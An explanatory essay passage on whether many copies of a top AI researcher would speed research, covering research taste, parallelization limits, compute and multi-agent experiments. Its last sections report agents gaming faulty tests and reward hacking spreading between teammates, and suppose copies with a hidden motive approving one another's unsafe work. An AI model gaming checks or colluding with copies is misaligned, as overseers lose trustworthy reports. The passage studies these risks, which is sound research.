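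The test is a limited measure of taste. The people it treats as experts had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so they were not necessarily among the field's best. It also measures agreement with their opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and selected the confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. If people can barely agree on which proposals are good, they may also struggle to identify which of their colleagues have good taste, which is another reason for caution about the survey of eight AI researchers.

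The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals with the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Somebody who chooses research problems has to be able to reject a question, because even a good answer to an unimportant question is a poor research project.

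Training may encourage this kind of mistake. A developer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests and reward the model when it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that it is much harder to judge whether research contributes substantially to its field. The answer may take years to emerge, and in some areas, such as forecasting the risks of future AI systems, researchers may have nothing to check a judgement against when they have to make it. Models therefore get far more practice at solving problems than at choosing them, and far better feedback.

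Companies face the same difficulty when they decide which model to copy. Testing a model on hundreds of problems reduces the role of luck, but well-defined problems are the easiest to score, so a model could come first in every such test and still have ordinary research taste.

A good deal of useful research has clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Public benchmarks already measure many of these failures, so the automated researchers could check whether an idea had worked. Likewise, the famous open problems that AI tools now help to solve in theoretical computer science had already been stated precisely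 and recognised as important. In such work, a company could get most of the benefit of copying a model even if the model lacked exceptional taste.

For research with less definite goals, the survey of AI company staff allows a rough estimate of how much taste matters. If selecting experiments accounts for a factor of 3.25 out of 6.25, copies that had only median taste but matched the best researchers at everything else would capture the remaining factor of about 1.9.

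A company could make up for some of this by having its best people choose the problems for the copies. One research director can guide hundreds of workers, so good taste already spreads through a company without copying anyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this arrangement once AI can do all the coding but not yet all the research. They estimate that progress would then be about five times as fast as with humans alone, and 25 times as fast once AI can choose the problems too. As long as people have to choose the problems, a company that wants more good directors has to hire them from the same limited pool.

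## What limits would a workforce of copies still meet?

Copies of an excellent researcher would still duplicate one another's work, and they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. If ten copies make the same discovery, the company has one discovery. Economists represent both losses with the parallelization exponent, λ:

speed of progress ∝ (research effort)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41%, and a company needs four times the effort to go twice as fast.

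The table applies this to the ranking example, where 10,000 copies of the best person supplied 50 or 7.5 times as much effort as the best 10,000 people.

| λ | Gain in speed from 50 times the effort | Gain in speed from 7.5 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Copying still beats hiring at every value in the table, but a low λ removes most of the advantage.

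### Where the values of λ come from

Researchers mostly assume a value for λ rather than measure it, and their values range from about 0.3 to 1. Ekerdt and Wu's equation for new ideas raises quality-weighted effort to a power of 1. Nunn and colleagues' model of knowledge as a single ladder gives 0.5, because most members of a large community are catching up at any moment. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3 for running 30 times as many AI researchers implies a λ of about 0.32. They expect more from speed than from numbers, because a fast researcher can get through a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, and 30 slow researchers can't do those steps in parallel.

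History can't easily supply a better value, because progress per researcher falls both when researchers duplicate work and when problems get harder. A common model includes both effects:

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If technology grows at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which gives

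λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of effort

Forethought reports an estimate of this ratio by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. For image-recognition software, the median was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. A ratio of 1.4 fits λ = 1 with β = 0.71 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.36 equally well. A sudden 50-fold increase in effort would initially make progress 50 times as fast if λ is 1, but about seven times as fast if λ is 0.5. To measure λ on its own, someone would have to change the amount of effort suddenly and observe the result before the problems got harder.

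### Would λ be different for copies?

Estimates from human headcounts may be too low for copies, because they can mix duplication with dilution. Suppose a field hires the best people first and ability falls with rank r as r^(−s). The total ability of N researchers then grows as N^(1−s), so

speed of progress ∝ N^(λ(1−s))

Comparing progress with the number of researchers measures λ(1 − s), which may be mistaken for λ. If the measured value is 0.5, the true λ is 0.67 with s = 1/4 and 1 with s = 1/2. In the second case, weaker recruits explain the whole shortfall from 1, and equally able copies would have no penalty for working in parallel. The correction disappears if the pool of talent grew as fast as the field. It also doesn't apply to Nunn and colleagues' 0.5, because everyone in their model is equally able.

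Shared ideas, however, can lead copies to duplicate one another's work. Suppose 100 workers face 100 equally promising approaches to a problem. If a manager assigns each worker a different approach, they cover all 100. If the workers choose independently at random, they cover about 63. If each has a 50% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise chooses at random among the rest, they cover only about 40. People with different training may behave more like the random choosers, while copies with the same training may share a favourite.

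So λ could be higher or lower for copies than for people, depending on how well the owner can keep the copies from all trying the same thing.

### A ceiling on useful parallel work

The formula with λ sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ equal to 0.5, a company that applied a million times as much effort would immediately progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

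Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology". It covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would be one example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. In his model, the scarcer of the two sets the pace:

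useful effort = the smaller of (available effort, effort that current methods can absorb)

If current methods can use the work of at most 10,000 researchers, a company with 100,000 copies progresses no faster than one with 10,000. Better methods would raise this limit, and the copies could work on those too.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Progress accelerates as in models with no ceiling |
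| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology advances | Progress still keeps accelerating, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than today but doesn't keep accelerating |

One limit is that some steps have to wait for others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten an experiment whose calculations each depend on the last. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat two human researchers, and suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of research into hours. The nine copies worked for a total of 800 hours, which would be 48 minutes each if split among 1,000 copies. But a single training run in the experiment could take nearly two hours, and the copies improved their methods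 over many rounds of testing. A thousand copies could try more ideas in each round, but they couldn't finish in 48 minutes.

The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do and learn from one another's results. Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He expects this to raise the limit a good deal, but perhaps only once.

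Nobody knows how high the ceiling on progress would be for a workforce of copies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, so we can learn little about that ceiling from past growth.

If a laboratory can use only so many researchers, copies beyond that limit would add nothing, but copying the best researcher would still help. A laboratory with room for only 1,000 researchers could fill every place with copies of the best one, which raised effort 16-fold in the ranking example with s = 1/2.

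### Researchers or computing power?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that leading companies have too little of it to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth. Most of what the companies have goes to fairly predictable improvements for the next model.

Forethought estimates that the hardware needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But that hardware would not be enough for each copy to also train large models of its own.

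A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers and computing power contribute to research in the proportions one third and two thirds, roughly how AI companies have divided their research spending:

research effort = (researchers)^(1/3) × (computing power)^(2/3)

If computing power stays fixed, 50 times as much work from researchers raises research effort only 3.7-fold. With λ equal to 0.5, that makes progress 1.9 times as fast. By the same calculation, a 7.5-fold gain from copying makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

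The formula assumes that good researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments. One attempt to test this, posted on an online forum, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies needed the two in fixed proportions, they should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people. They didn't, which suggests that researchers can readily replace computing power.

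But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed more computing power. When the analysis counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the result reversed. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, fell from 2.6 to about zero. At zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether small experiments can replace large ones. The analysis covered only four companies and many of its figures were guesses, so neither estimate of the elasticity is reliable.

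Forethought thinks that companies could get round much of the shortage because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could run nearly three times as many experiments of a given kind after a year. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to test on ever larger models.

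One of the best methods from the nine Claude copies' small experiments didn't carry over to a much larger model. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied the method badly, so this is weak evidence that small experiments mislead. The copies' best method did carry over to other subjects on small models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, it closed 94% of the performance gap on new maths tasks and 47% on new coding tasks.

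Scarce computing power makes having many copies less valuable. It also makes good judgement more valuable, because a researcher who chooses experiments well wastes fewer of them. A company that is short of computing power should therefore care more about which researcher it copies than about how many copies it runs.

Some research needs no experiments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent here is a copy of a model that can use tools and work through a task alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the run lasted four days and would cost an outside customer several million dollars. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the other 9,999 added. OpenAI's researchers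 also did some of the coordination, moving agents between versions of the problem and passing insights from one group to another.

### What happens as more agents join?

Trammell proposes a direct test in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Most experiments so far have been smaller or less direct.

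*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares one agent with four on four tasks. Four agents did better on three of them, and on a programming-contest problem their average best score was 21% higher. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which was the task most like AI research and had agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Progress also slowed. In the second half of the run, the four agents' score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2%.

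Adding agents did even less in *AI-Supervisor* (2026), which tests a system that looks for gaps in existing research. The best proposal's score stayed at about 4 with one, three, five and seven agents. The average score rose from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then fell to 3.19 with seven. But the system keeps only the gaps that several agents agree on, so extra agents partly serve to reject proposals rather than find new ones.

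Zarov and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to an estimate of λ for equal copies. They trained one model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all using the same network, so there was no dilution. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the team scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. Much of the team's advantage came from doing more work. Across all the tests, a single agent that wrote as much text as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. But the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

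If nine agents work three times as fast as one, λ is 0.5, since 9^0.5 = 3. The true value would be higher if some of the nine were often idle. λ would probably differ for research, because most of these tests were shorter tasks with known answers. Training also mattered, since two other models that had not practised working in this kind of team did worse in a team than alone on 12 of the 16 tests.

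For larger groups, Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of one to 100 agents. On tasks lasting 24 hours, scores kept rising with team size, but each additional agent added less. That fits a λ below 1 and suggests any ceiling for those tasks lies above 100 agents. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who compared 260 arrangements of agents and found that teamwork helped less when the single agent was stronger. A company that copied its best model might therefore gain less from teamwork than these experiments with weaker models suggest.

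The limits depend heavily on the type of work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared what they learned. They kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, 266 in all, because one agent's search rarely depended on another's. But in the parts of the code that agents working separately had also searched, the two groups found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. So the work divided well, but communication didn't clearly make it more efficient.

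Agents did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game, and the share of code changes that the group accepted fell as the groups grew. The fall was steep for two older models. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by not editing one another's files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, but the improvement between models suggests that Trammell's ceiling can rise without anyone redesigning the team.

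A team of agents also has to be worth its cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building software, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. A company could often do better by letting one agent think for longer.

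Experience inside AI companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company can attribute to AI, although Anthropic can run many copies of its models. Limits on parallel work could be one reason, but the company also judges the model to be far from able to replace its researchers, which could explain the result on its own.

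### Do copies have the same ideas?

Copies often converge on the same ideas unless somebody prevents it. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. When it asked another group to build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another.

The same thing happened in research. Wen and colleagues ran their team of nine copies in two ways. In one, each copy received a different research direction at the start. In the other, the copies chose their own directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a better result. A team with assigned directions also achieved the success against human researchers, so that success reflects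 the choice of directions as well as the ability of the copies.

Sharing notes is not enough to prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that were rewriting a software library and could see one another's notes and finished attempts. Two of them independently chose the same next step. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, and one recorded it in the shared notes, but they soon duplicated another feature. One agent had announced its plan for that feature, but the other would have known only if it had reread the right note. Within 13 minutes they had built both features twice, and the duplicates did not improve the best score.

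Agents that share their experience do better when they also have different roles. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways to organize agents that were trying to make programs run faster. Agents with shared experience and specialized roles produced programs with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than agents that shared experience but had no roles. They did better in all seven comparisons.

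Roles can't help if no copy can think of the right idea. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in a small part of the range of possible ideas, and warns that adding agents may not solve this. Trammell makes a similar point about today's models. He writes that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

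### Shared faults

Copies also share mistakes, which makes them poor at checking one another's work. If each reviewer misses one error in five, three reviewers who make unrelated mistakes would together miss less than 1% of errors, while three copies with identical blind spots would still miss 20%.

This matters most in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, because errors in that field can be hard to detect. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the copies found shortcuts that raised their scores without solving the problem. On the maths tasks, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. The researchers could catch this because they had a clear measure of success and knew what a real solution should involve. If a copied researcher had a hidden motive to make unsafe models look safe, its copies would share that motive and might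 approve one another's work.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that rarely misbehave alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, but in teams 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

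But in the same experiments, this depended on the model and its instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With another model, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without that sentence or any earlier work to look at. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When a new agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat, most of the cheat's influence disappeared.

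A company can vary its copies by giving them different instructions, roles and working histories, and by keeping reviewers from seeing each other's work. It can also train them differently. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually think in more varied ways than human teams, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain. But different instructions may not remove a fault that all the copies acquired in training. A separately trained model would be a more independent reviewer, but if it is weaker, using it lowers the team's average ability.
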